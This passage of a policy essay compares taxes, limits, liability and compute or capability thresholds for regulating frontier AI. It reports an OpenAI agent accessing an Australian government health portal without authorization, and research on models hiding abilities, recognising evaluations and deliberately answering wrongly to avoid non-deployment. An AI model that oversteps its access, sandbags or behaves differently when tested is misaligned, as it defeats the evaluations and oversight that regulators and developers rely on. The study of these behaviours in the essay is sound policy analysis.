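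They can do this only if they know how large the cost error might be. Suppose the monthly cost is $20 million higher than expected in one case in a hundred. In that case, a charge of $32 million would lead the developer to test for only one month, and it would take a charge of $48 million to keep the developer testing for nine. But in ordinary cases, the higher charge would lead the developer to test for 17 or 21 months, leaving society $77 million worse off than under the requirement. If going over the cliff costs more than about $400 million, the fixed requirement is better than any flat charge. Only a charge that jumped at the cliff could avoid the problem, as it would if the charge schedule followed the damage.

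When officials don't know where the cliff is, a charge does better on average than a requirement. Suppose the cliff is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to 20 months, and going over it costs $200 million. Each month of testing then lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth $10 million. If the ordinary benefit is $20 million a month, the total benefit is a constant $30 million a month. As in the first row of the table, the charge gains $4 million. The requirement loses its main strength because nobody knows where to set it. If officials knew that the cliff lay within a narrow range, such as 8.5 to 9.5 months, expected damage would still rise steeply there.

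A fixed limit thus has its clearest advantage when officials know roughly where damage starts to rise sharply but not how much safety could cost. With AI, they know little about either. The EU and California set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, which gives little reason to think legislators have found that point.

### Planning for the worst

The comparisons so far are based on each instrument's average result. Kang (2026), also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, instead studies a regulator who wants the policy with the least bad worst case. The regulator knows the demand for a product and the average effect each unit used has on others, but not which users cause most of that effect.

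Kang's main example is vaccination, which benefits other people. Paying people to get vaccinated works well if those most likely to spread the disease accept the money, but it could achieve almost nothing if they refuse. A mandate reaches everyone, though that means vaccinating some people who gain little and endanger nobody. Even if the regulator can choose any schedule of payments, the safest intervention is a minimum quantity, or a maximum if the product does harm. Kang extends the result to Weitzman's kind of uncertainty.

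Kang's argument weakens Kaplow and Shavell's case for taxes over limits, which relies on averages. A charge for each user of a biology tool could fail in the way Kang describes, since a determined attacker may be the last customer the price deters. But the conclusion depends on the regulator knowing little. If officials know whether keener users tend to have larger or smaller effects on others, a uniform tax or subsidy can again be the best policy. A worst-case rule also ignores how likely the worst case is, and ignoring this is easier to defend for an engineered epidemic than for bad financial advice.

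### What the climate models found

Climate economists have put estimates into Weitzman's formula. In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer (1997) compared the best carbon tax with the best system of tradable emission permits. He ran a model of the world economy and climate with thousands of random combinations of growth, costs and damage. For 2010 alone, he estimated *B''* at −0.0012, *C''* at 5.4 and *s*² at 270. With these values, the formula favours the tax by about $25 billion, or $10 billion when discounted to 1995.

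His full simulation for the same year showed a much smaller advantage for the tax. The best tax gained about $2.5 billion compared with doing nothing, and the best permit system gained $0.3 billion. The formula ranked the instruments correctly but overstated the tax's advantage more than fourfold. It does not allow for two features of the simulation. Pizer's cost curve is not a straight line, and in about half of his scenarios emissions would have stayed below the best limit anyway, so the limit would have had no effect.

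When Pizer modeled the policies over many years, the best tax gained $337 billion and the best permit system $69 billion. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, also found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefits of a quantity limit.

The tax does so well because carbon dioxide accumulates. In 1995 the atmosphere held about 760 billion tons of carbon in greenhouse gases, and the world was adding around 10 billion a year. Even stopping all emissions for a year would barely change the total, so the last ton avoided is worth almost as much as the first. Stiglitz (2019) describes how the standard argument arrives at a single carbon price even if the world must not exceed some critical concentration. Each molecule stays in the air for so long that it hardly matters when it was emitted, and every ton counts equally toward that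 limit.

This reason for a flat benefit curve does not apply to the AI harms that worry people most, because a frontier release is not a small addition to a large stock of similar danger. The first model with a dangerous ability may account for most of the increase in risk, and later models with the same ability may add much less.

### Catastrophe in the climate models

Critics objected that Pizer's simulations had left out catastrophe. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer 2003) responded by changing the shape of the damage curve. In its model, the share of world output lost depends on the warming divided by three degrees Celsius, raised to a power. Six degrees of warming reduces output by 4.9% with a power of 2 and by about 45% with a power of 6. With a power of 12, warming does almost no harm below three degrees and destroys the economy above four.

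| Damage curve | Gain from the best tax | Gain from the best limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual (power of 2) | $138 billion | $20 billion |
| Catastrophic (power of 12) | More than $34 trillion | About $600 billion more than the tax |

Taxes did better than limits until the power in the damage function reached about 6. Beyond that limits did better, as Weitzman's reasoning predicts, but their advantage in the catastrophic case was less than 2% of the gain from either policy, and it did not exceed 10% in any version. Pizer concluded that "catastrophe avoidance is much more important than efficient catastrophe avoidance."

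He gives two explanations. First, both policies prevent the disaster, so both capture nearly all of the gain. Second, a limit on emissions doesn't control temperature directly, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon causes. Officials therefore have to set the limit lower than would usually be necessary, just as they have to set a tax higher. A limit on training compute has the same weakness, because systems trained with the same amount of compute can differ in how dangerous they are.

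Some of Pizer's assumptions favor limits and others favor taxes. He placed the cliff at exactly three degrees, which favors limits. When he let it lie almost anywhere from three degrees below the preindustrial temperature to nine degrees above, expected damage rose gradually again, as in the testing example with an unknown cliff. He also assumed that a tax could be high enough to rule out catastrophe, which favors taxes. He admits in a footnote that this might be impossible, and that his model allowed it because it contained only a finite number of possible futures. Those futures could leave out a rare cost shock, like the $20 million one in the testing example.

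The $34 trillion is also less reliable than it looks, because Pizer had to assume that emissions would fall sharply after 2060 at no cost. Without that assumption, what happened in the distant future would have outweighed any difference between policies in the first 50 years. The ranking and the small relative gap are more useful than the dollar figures.

### Losses with no natural ceiling

How steeply damage rises is separate from how likely the worst outcomes are. In later work on climate change, Weitzman argued that the risk may be fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. Extreme outcomes can then dominate the cost-benefit analysis.

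Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss, a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and so on. Each step adds $100 million to the expected loss. An official who counted losses up to $1 trillion would get a total of $300 million, while one who counted up to $100 trillion would get $500 million. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the total would be about $111 million in both cases.

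A fat tail makes the right levy hard to calculate, because much of the levy depends on losses that nobody has seen. A threshold may be no easier to set, since the regulator has to weigh the same losses against the benefits of release to decide how much risk to allow.

The chance of a catastrophe can be a reason for a stricter policy without settling whether a tax or a limit is better. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Carbon When We Don't Know the Right Price* considers whether the chance of a climate catastrophe justifies a much larger carbon tax as a kind of insurance, which would raise the price rather than replace it with a limit. In Pizer's catastrophic case, the best tax for 2060 rose from $30 a ton of carbon under gradual damage to more than $500, and the best permit level fell from nearly 34 billion tons to less than 8 billion. Getting the level wrong could do far more harm than choosing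 the second-best instrument.

### Several developers

The testing example has a single developer, but several companies build frontier systems. Weitzman found that prices do better when there are more producers, if their costs vary independently and one producer's output can replace another's. A charge leads companies with low costs to do more and those with high costs to do less. Their deviations partly cancel out, so the total strays less from the target.

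In the steepest row of the table, the charge does $16 million worse than the requirement. If five developers with independent costs shared the task equally, and each faced a cost error of the same size as before, the two would do equally well. With ten developers, the charge would do $2 million better.

Frontier AI does not fit these conditions well. Weitzman expected producers with similar technology to have closely correlated costs, and if the correlation were perfect, the group would behave like one producer. Leading developers train similar models on similar chips, so a surprise in the cost of safety would probably affect them all.

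The more serious difficulty is that one developer's caution may not make up for another's carelessness. It can if the harm is a total, such as the amount of fraud that all chatbots make possible, but not if a single bad release is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose five developers with independent costs each face the cliff at nine months and the charge of $30 million. Each has an even chance of stopping too early and going over the cliff, so the probability that at least one does is 31 in 32. The case for a limit, or at least for a higher charge, therefore gets stronger as the number of developers grows.

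### When officials can revise the policy

In Weitzman's model, officials choose a price or a quantity and cannot change it for some time. He noted that the two instruments would not differ if officials could revise their choice continually and companies responded at once. Real governments fall somewhere between these extremes.

Pizer and Prest study a government that revises its policy after learning more about costs and benefits. In their model, companies hold permits that they can save for later or borrow from the future. If companies expect a stricter limit next period, permits become more valuable now, so the companies cut back immediately. The government can therefore correct a mistake in the first allocation by adjusting the second. A tax has no such effect, because a company that expects a higher tax next year still pays this year's rate.

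With the middle row's costs and benefits, a fixed charge would do $4 million better than a fixed limit across two periods. With revisions, permits that companies can carry over, and no uncertainty about benefits, the charge would instead do about $0.7 million worse. In this model a charge is never better, whatever the slopes.

The American market for sulphur dioxide permits shows that companies respond to expected changes in regulation, whether stricter or weaker, before they take effect. In 2004 the government began to consider stricter limits for 2010, and the permit price rose years before they could apply. From 2006 the price fell as the Environmental Protection Agency reconsidered the new rule, which courts later threw out.

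Pizer and Prest therefore add political "noise", or policy changes that reflect lobbying or legal obstacles instead of better evidence. Taxes can then be the better choice again, because they delay the effect of a bad revision. The comparison no longer depends on the slopes but on whether evidence or noise changes policy more. Companies' expectations are central to the published version, *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019).

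Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, reaches a different conclusion using a model where the regulator cannot revise the policy until the cycle ends. In that model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats permits that companies can save and borrow, and the original formula determines which of the two is better. The two results are compatible because saving and borrowing help when companies anticipate a well-judged correction, and Weitzman's model allows no correction within the cycle.

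The advantage that Pizer and Prest found for limits mostly does not apply to AI, because designation thresholds give developers nothing to trade or save for later. Pizer and Prest find that without such trading, Weitzman's ranking still holds for the period before the first revision. Future AI permits could be different, but the dispute over federal pre-emption suggests that lawsuits and elections would change the rules at least as much as new evidence about danger would.

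### Why the formula does not rank liability

Weitzman compared one fixed price with one fixed quantity. He knew that a price or quantity that varied with circumstances would do better than either, but set that option aside as too complicated for officials to draw up. Liability varies with circumstances without officials having to specify how, because the amount owed depends on the harm that occurs.

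Suppose the developer in the cliff example knows where the cliff is and would have to pay for all the harm. When costs are high, it tests for nine months, because if it tested for only eight, as it would under the $30 million charge, it would have to pay for the additional loss. When costs are low, it tests for twelve months. On average this gains $3.5 million over the fixed requirement, compared with $3 million for the $32 million charge. The developer needs no margin of safety when costs are low, because it would have stayed well clear of the cliff anyway.

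A steep damage curve is therefore not in itself an argument against liability. But liability works only if the developer knows about the sharp rise in damage and can pay for the harm it causes by passing that point. The $32 million charge does not require the developer to know about the rise.

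## Who knows more about the danger

Liability worked in the cliff example only because the developer knew where the cliff was. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors that decide between liability and regulation: the difference between what injurers and officials know, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

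Shavell suggests in his 1983 paper that societies have, very roughly, chosen sensibly between liability and regulation. They leave most everyday accidents to liability, because no agency could know much about a particular tree in someone's backyard. They regulate where the danger is obvious, as with speeding past a school, or where judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that an agency may be better able to use. Frontier AI fits neither description well, because the developer knows the system best, but much of the danger depends on attackers and defences that the developer can't see.

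### One standard for unequal parties

Shavell's model covers many parties who could each cause an accident. Each party knows *h*, the harm its own accident would do. The regulator knows only how *h* varies across the group, so it has to require everyone to spend the same amount on care. Its best choice is the amount that would be right for a party with average *h*. Safer parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little.

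Under liability, each party decides how much care to take based on its own *h*. But a party with assets of *y* that faces a lawsuit with probability *q* expects an accident to cost it only *q* times *h* or *y*, whichever is smaller. So it takes more care as *h* rises, though less than it should, and stops adding care once *h* passes *y*.

In Shavell's numerical example, *h* is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. A party that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *e*<sup>−0.1*x*</sup>, so each extra dollar cuts the chance by about a tenth. Care is at the first-best level when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

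0.1 × *e*<sup>−0.1*x*</sup> × *h* = 1, which gives *x* = 10 ln(0.1*h*).

For the average party, with an *h* of $55,000, this comes to $86.12, which is the best uniform standard. The table shows what three parties would spend on care under each rule, and the average cost of care and expected harm across the whole group.

| Rule | *h* = $10,000 | *h* = $55,000 | *h* = $100,000 | Average total cost |
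|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | $69.08 | $86.12 | $92.10 | $94.62 |
| Uniform standard | $86.12 | $86.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 |
| Liability, $80,000 in assets, 90% chance of suit | $68.02 | $85.07 | $88.82 | $94.73 |
| Liability, $70,000 in assets, 65% chance of suit | $64.77 | $81.82 | $84.23 | $96.17 |
| Liability, $60,000 in assets, 50% chance of suit | $62.15 | $79.19 | $80.06 | $99.44 |

Shavell ranks liability above the standard in the first two liability cases and below it in the third. By his own formulas, however, the two are nearly equal in the second case, with the standard about five cents cheaper.

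Most of the standard's waste comes from the safest parties. A party with an *h* of $10,000 spends an extra $17.04 to prevent $8.18 of expected harm. The most dangerous party saves $5.98 and causes an extra $8.18 of expected harm, so the net loss to society is a quarter as large.

The standard does better when the parties are more alike. If every *h* lay between $50,000 and $60,000, a standard of $86.12 would cost less than five cents more than the first-best for any party. Liability with a 90% chance of suit would cost about six cents more, even though parties with $80,000 could pay for all the harm.

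These figures leave out administrative costs. Shavell supposes in a note that each accident costs the legal system about $200. With an accident probability of about 0.0003, that adds around six cents per party (he gives 18 cents). Checking every party's compliance with a standard would probably cost more, although random checks would be cheaper.

A tax would have the same weakness as the standard if officials knew only the average harm. Suppose they could observe each party's care and charged each party $55,000 times its chance of an accident. Every party would then spend $86.12 on care, just as under the standard. In the testing example, a tax could do better than a requirement because the developer knew its own costs. Liability also makes use of what the developer knows about the harm.

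### When the regulator knows something too

Shavell then extends the model so that the party and the regulator each know something the other doesn't. Harm now has two parts. The first part depends on the party's own circumstances, and only the party knows it. It is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $90,000. The second part is the same for everybody, and only the regulator knows whether it is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The parties consider these three amounts equally likely, so they expect $10,000.

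The regulator can set the standard at $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80, depending on what it knows, but a liable party can't adjust its spending this way. If its own part is $30,000, it has $80,000 in assets and it faces a 90% chance of being sued, it spends $81.89 whatever the common part is. That is $3.28 too little if the common part is $20,000 and $1.83 too much if it is zero.

Liability alone still does better than the standards alone in this example. The regulator's private knowledge covers a range of only $20,000, while the parties' covers $90,000.

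A larger hidden danger reverses the result. Suppose the common part is $200,000, but the parties still expect $10,000. The regulator would require $101.06 of care, and the total cost for an average party would be $111.06. Under liability, the same party would spend $85.07 on care, and the total cost would be $134.57. Telling the party the true figure would reduce the total cost only to $122.85, because the party could never pay more than $80,000 and so would raise its spending only to $88.82.

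The extension assumes that the regulator does not tell the parties what it knows. Shavell justifies this by saying that such information can be too complex or technical to pass on. That is not very convincing for AI developers, who employ many of the people best able to understand it. Secrecy is a better reason, since a government may be unwilling to reveal which attackers it is watching or which of its own systems are weak.

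### What a developer knew about a Medicare portal

AI developers hold the models, the records of what the models did and most of the test results. An episode in Australia shows how much this can matter, and that holding the records doesn't mean knowing what is in them.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI had asked the model to research medical spending. The company was using it only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

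OpenAI discovered the access only after a separate July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, 54 days after it occurred. The company notified the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

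For the first 54 days, neither the developer nor the government appears to have known about the access. The government's systems had missed it as well, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. For the next 29 days, only the developer knew. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes and concedes that it should have handled its response better.

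OpenAI's first account was also unreliable. In its September email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which summarizes the company's later statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A regulator that relied on the email would have underestimated the incident.

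The delay exposes a problem that Shavell's model leaves out. He treats the chance of a lawsuit as fixed, but a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue over it. If only the developer knows, it can lower that chance by keeping quiet, so the private knowledge that makes liability attractive can also weaken it. In his example, for parties that can pay in full, liability costs about six cents more than the first-best when the chance of suit is 90%. If silence cut the chance to 50%, liability would cost $3.07 more than the first-best, about twice the average waste under the uniform standard.

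OpenAI did eventually tell the government, but the case involved little money, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, adds that the agent broke no current law and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The episode shows how slowly information can reach a government. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if disclosure could cost it billions, since the temptation to stay silent would presumably be stronger.

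Officials can demand information. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, for example, let the European Commission request documents from a provider and evaluate its model. But officials need some idea of what to ask for, and in July nobody outside OpenAI had a reason to ask about a Medicare portal.

### Making developers tell

OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat of its breaches (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament that month that they would welcome a duty to report security incidents their agents cause. They also acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents (ČT24, *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený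 s OpenAI*).

The Australian government announced its response on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions their models take against the developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a planned regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. Another proposal would make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

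A reporting duty would give officials some of the developer's knowledge, which helps whichever instrument they use. Victims would also learn that they have someone to sue. But if every discovery led to a penalty, companies could be discouraged from searching their records. HeadTopics reports that in Australia, companies that notify the government in time are likely to get some protection from penalties, which may partly prevent this problem.

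A duty to report what the company has found would have shortened the 29-day delay but not necessarily the 54 days before it. To shorten those 54 days, the law would also have to require developers to review their agents' activity within a set time. The government would also need to pass such reports on faster.

### What governments know

Governments' clearest advantage is knowledge of threats. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before. The agency also found that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia or its allies. A developer can test whether its model finds security flaws, but it is less likely to know which hostile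 groups are looking for such a tool and what they intend to target.

Some of this information has to stay secret. The Australian government has not published the full review it ordered after the Medicare incident, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. This is close to Shavell's extension, where the regulator can act on information it doesn't share with the parties.

Governments and outside evaluators can also compare models from several developers. A company may think its model is ordinary because it resembles the previous one, while an evaluator who has tested rival models can see that it is unusually dangerous. These comparisons depend on the evaluators' skill and the access that developers grant. After the November announcement, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the qualified people were in the government's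 plan.

Governments aren't the only ones who know about weaknesses, even in public systems. In October, outside researchers used a powerful OpenAI model to uncover serious security holes in a programming language on which much of the web depends. The Australian government knew which of its sites mattered most, but it had to take several sites offline to patch flaws that these outsiders had found.

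AI therefore looks more like the extension than the basic model, because developers and governments each know about a different part of the same risk. Shavell adds the two parts together, but multiplying them often seems more realistic for AI. A model that can break into computers does little damage if the likely targets are well defended, and a great deal if they are not. Suppose the targets' hidden weakness makes every accident twice as harmful as developers expect. A developer that thinks its system could do $10 million of harm overlooks another $10 million, and one that expects $1 billion overlooks another $1 billion. The government's information is then most valuable for the most capable systems.

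### How much the regulator needs to know

Shavell's regulator sets one standard because it can't tell the parties apart. That assumption is realistic for millions of drivers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Officials could examine each one and improve on a uniform rule without knowing everything.

Suppose the regulator in his first example could tell only whether a party's *h* was above $55,000. The regulator would require $80.86 of care from the safer group and $89.62 from the more dangerous one. The average total cost would fall from $96.12 to $95.19, which removes more than half of the waste. Liability with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit would still be better, at $94.73, but the two standards would clearly beat liability with $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit.

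Evaluations could allow this kind of sorting if their results track expected harm well enough. A law that imposes the same duties on every developer above a threshold based only on training compute is closer to Shavell's single standard. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate individual models, which allows finer distinctions but creates more work for officials.

The gain also depends on who supplies the information. If developers chose the tests and reported only favorable results, the regulator would put some dangerous systems in the safer group. Independent testing costs more, but it lets the regulator check what developers report.

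### When neither side knows

Developers often don't know how a new system will behave, and a government may know even less. Suppose that the parties in Shavell's first example, like the regulator, know only the range of *h* and not their own value. With $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, each party would spend $84.64 on care, and the average total cost would be $96.24. Liability would be 12 cents more expensive than the uniform standard, instead of $1.39 cheaper, because the parties would no longer have better knowledge to offset the weaker incentive that comes from limited assets and the chance of avoiding suit. A levy on the average expected harm would again lead everyone to spend $86.12, because the state collects it before an accident.

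But liability also gives the parties a reason to learn their own *h*. A party that knew its *h* could adjust its care and save $1.35 on average, so it would pay up to that much for a test. The information would be worth only slightly more to society, $1.51. Under the uniform standard, the party would have to spend $86.12 whatever the test showed, so it wouldn't pay anything for the test. The same is true of a levy that ignores the result.

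This supports Weil's view that liability encourages safety research, at least when rivals can't copy the results. A regulator or tax authority can also encourage developers to learn about the danger by requiring tests, or by lowering the levy for those whose tests show less danger.

None of the instruments makes anyone guard against a danger that nobody suspects. If both sides believed that accidents did $55,000 of harm on average when the true figure was ten times that, parties would spend $86.12 instead of the $109.15 justified by the true average, whether they faced the standard, the levy or even liability for the full harm. A court would eventually award the right damages, and later developers could learn from the verdict, but the lesson would come too late if the first accident was catastrophic.

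A threshold can still require general precautions for every powerful system before anyone has identified a specific danger. These could include limiting what an agent can reach during training and promptly reviewing its activity. Officials could have imposed either rule without foreseeing the Medicare incident. They would still have to decide which systems the rules cover and how much caution is worth paying for. If the danger turned out to be small, developers and their customers would bear the cost.

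## What a threshold or levy can measure

Officials who set a threshold or a levy can't wait for harm as a court can, so they need a measure they can observe beforehand that tracks the harm a system is likely to do. For a threshold, the measure only has to be good enough to sort systems correctly into those above the line and those below it. For a levy, officials also have to convert the measure into an amount of money, and neither 10²⁵ operations nor a score of 70% on a biology test implies a particular amount.

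Faivre and Cen add that a levy meant to change behaviour needs a base that officials can verify from records and that the taxpayer can still reduce.

### Weitzman's mine

In a footnote to his 1974 article, Weitzman pointed out that prices may be at a great disadvantage where continuous measurement costs much more than a pass-fail test. His example was an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. Regulators can't meter the pollutant seeping into the ground, so they can't tax it by the ton, but they can easily check whether the mine uses the required anti-pollution technology.

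An inspector can verify some AI precautions without estimating how much harm they prevent. Examples are keeping model files on a secured network and blocking an agent's internet access during training. Weitzman's remark favours a mandate for such precautions.

It applies less well to tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that builds a working attack on a hardened browser has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor tools or too little time. These tests are also expensive because many need scarce experts.

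A price can also depend on a pass-fail result. Insurers of underground fuel tanks, for example, charged more for single-walled tanks than for double-walled ones. Weitzman's point counts against a levy meant to vary continuously with harm, but much less against one with two or three rates.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have favoured training compute largely because a developer can count it early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to count it, one of which is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

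The other method multiplies the model's parameters by the number of tokens it trains on and by six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross a threshold. No test of the finished model can give such early warning, and the Medicare incident showed that a model can cause trouble while its developer is still using it only internally.

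Compute also gives some indication of a model's ability. Across 231 language models, larger training runs generally produced models that were better at predicting text. But under the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, and compute is a poor predictor of performance on individual tasks, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

Ranking models by training compute can place a weaker model above a more capable one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which improves particular skills. From late 2024, better post-training let them cut pre-training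 compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training, instead of $200 million, to reach the same performance.

At that ratio, a developer could match a model that once took 5 × 10²⁵ operations by using about 5.4 × 10²⁴, roughly half the EU figure. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again. A threshold can still cover both models in a reversal like this if both are above it, but a levy on each operation would have charged OpenAI less for the better model.

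### Capability that training compute leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computation each time it runs, known as inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. It finds that no existing threshold law ties a duty to inference.

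This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, but adds that developers are quickly finding ways to use more.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring training and inference compute together, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of another's training compute and a hundred times its inference compute would get the same score. However, somebody would have to choose the weights, and customers decide after release how much inference to buy. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests the simpler fix of keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ for ordinary models and using a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

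Developers can also avoid a compute threshold through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells a distilled version that falls below the threshold. This works only if regulators don't check unreleased models.

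The amount of compute attributed to a model also depends on the counting rules. Erben and colleagues would count the operations that directly change the released model's parameters. They would leave out the compute used to produce training data with another model, although a recital of the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count. If a developer combined ten models of 10²⁵ operations each into one, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. They admit that this could let developers hide operations, but had seen no evidence that the practice would become common.

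Officials mostly have to rely on developers to report the total themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all done so. Erben and colleagues would require developers to use both counting methods, so that a developer who wanted to misreport would have to falsify two figures. But honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, which gives a developer just above the threshold room to report a lower number. Cloud companies could check the figures against their own records, but around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

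### A number that dates in both directions

The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A developer that started at a fixed threshold and kept pace with this trend would be using 16 times that much compute two years later. More and more models therefore cross the threshold, including some that are no longer considered advanced. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10²⁵ operations at dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

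As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that abilities that appear at the frontier will be widely available in less than a year. A threshold that rises with the frontier covers the first model that can do something dangerous, but it may miss models that can do the same soon afterward with less compute.

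How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. If officials want early notice of new dangers, they should raise it as the frontier advances. If they want safeguards on every model that could help make a weapon, they should lower it, which would require them to supervise many more developers. Those who want to ban the largest training runs also disagree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would make training illegal above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

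### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do avoids most of these problems. It doesn't matter whether the ability came from pre-training, distillation or long reasoning, as long as the testers run the model the way an attacker would.

Testers may fail to uncover a model's abilities. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the user gave a password, then tried to reveal them without it. Clever prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, the best-hidden ability emerged only when the researchers trained the model further. A regulator that stopped at prompting would have classed that model as harmless. Because the researchers hid the abilities on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but it shows that a low score can reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's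 ability.

Even for an ordinary model, a test before post-training may badly understate what the model will be able to do a few months later if, as in Epoch's illustration, $2 million of post-training can replace $180 million of pre-training.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from each group, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

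*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when they believed they were being tested. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 learned that a model that did too well on a chemistry test would not be deployed, and it deliberately gave some wrong answers. This was a single contrived scenario, but the same behaviour would defeat a threshold based on test results.

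Under either a threshold or a levy, a developer gains from a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, so it has less reason to look hard for them. It could also train a model to refuse the test questions while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. Independent testers reduce this problem if they have enough access to retrain the model.

Public tests also become outdated quickly. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a benchmark no longer distinguishes dangerous models from ordinary ones. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that benchmarks change too fast and are too poorly standardized for the law to rely on them fully. It calls compute an imperfect but more practical measure for now, and asks for a capability-based route as an alternative. Companies that could choose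 between the two would presumably pick whichever was less strict for them.

### Revenue and expert judgment

Revenue is much easier to check, because auditors already check it. It also shows which companies can afford extra duties, which helps explain the $500 million figure in the California and New York laws. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with rich investors and no sales could train a model as capable as its largest rival's, and a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it.

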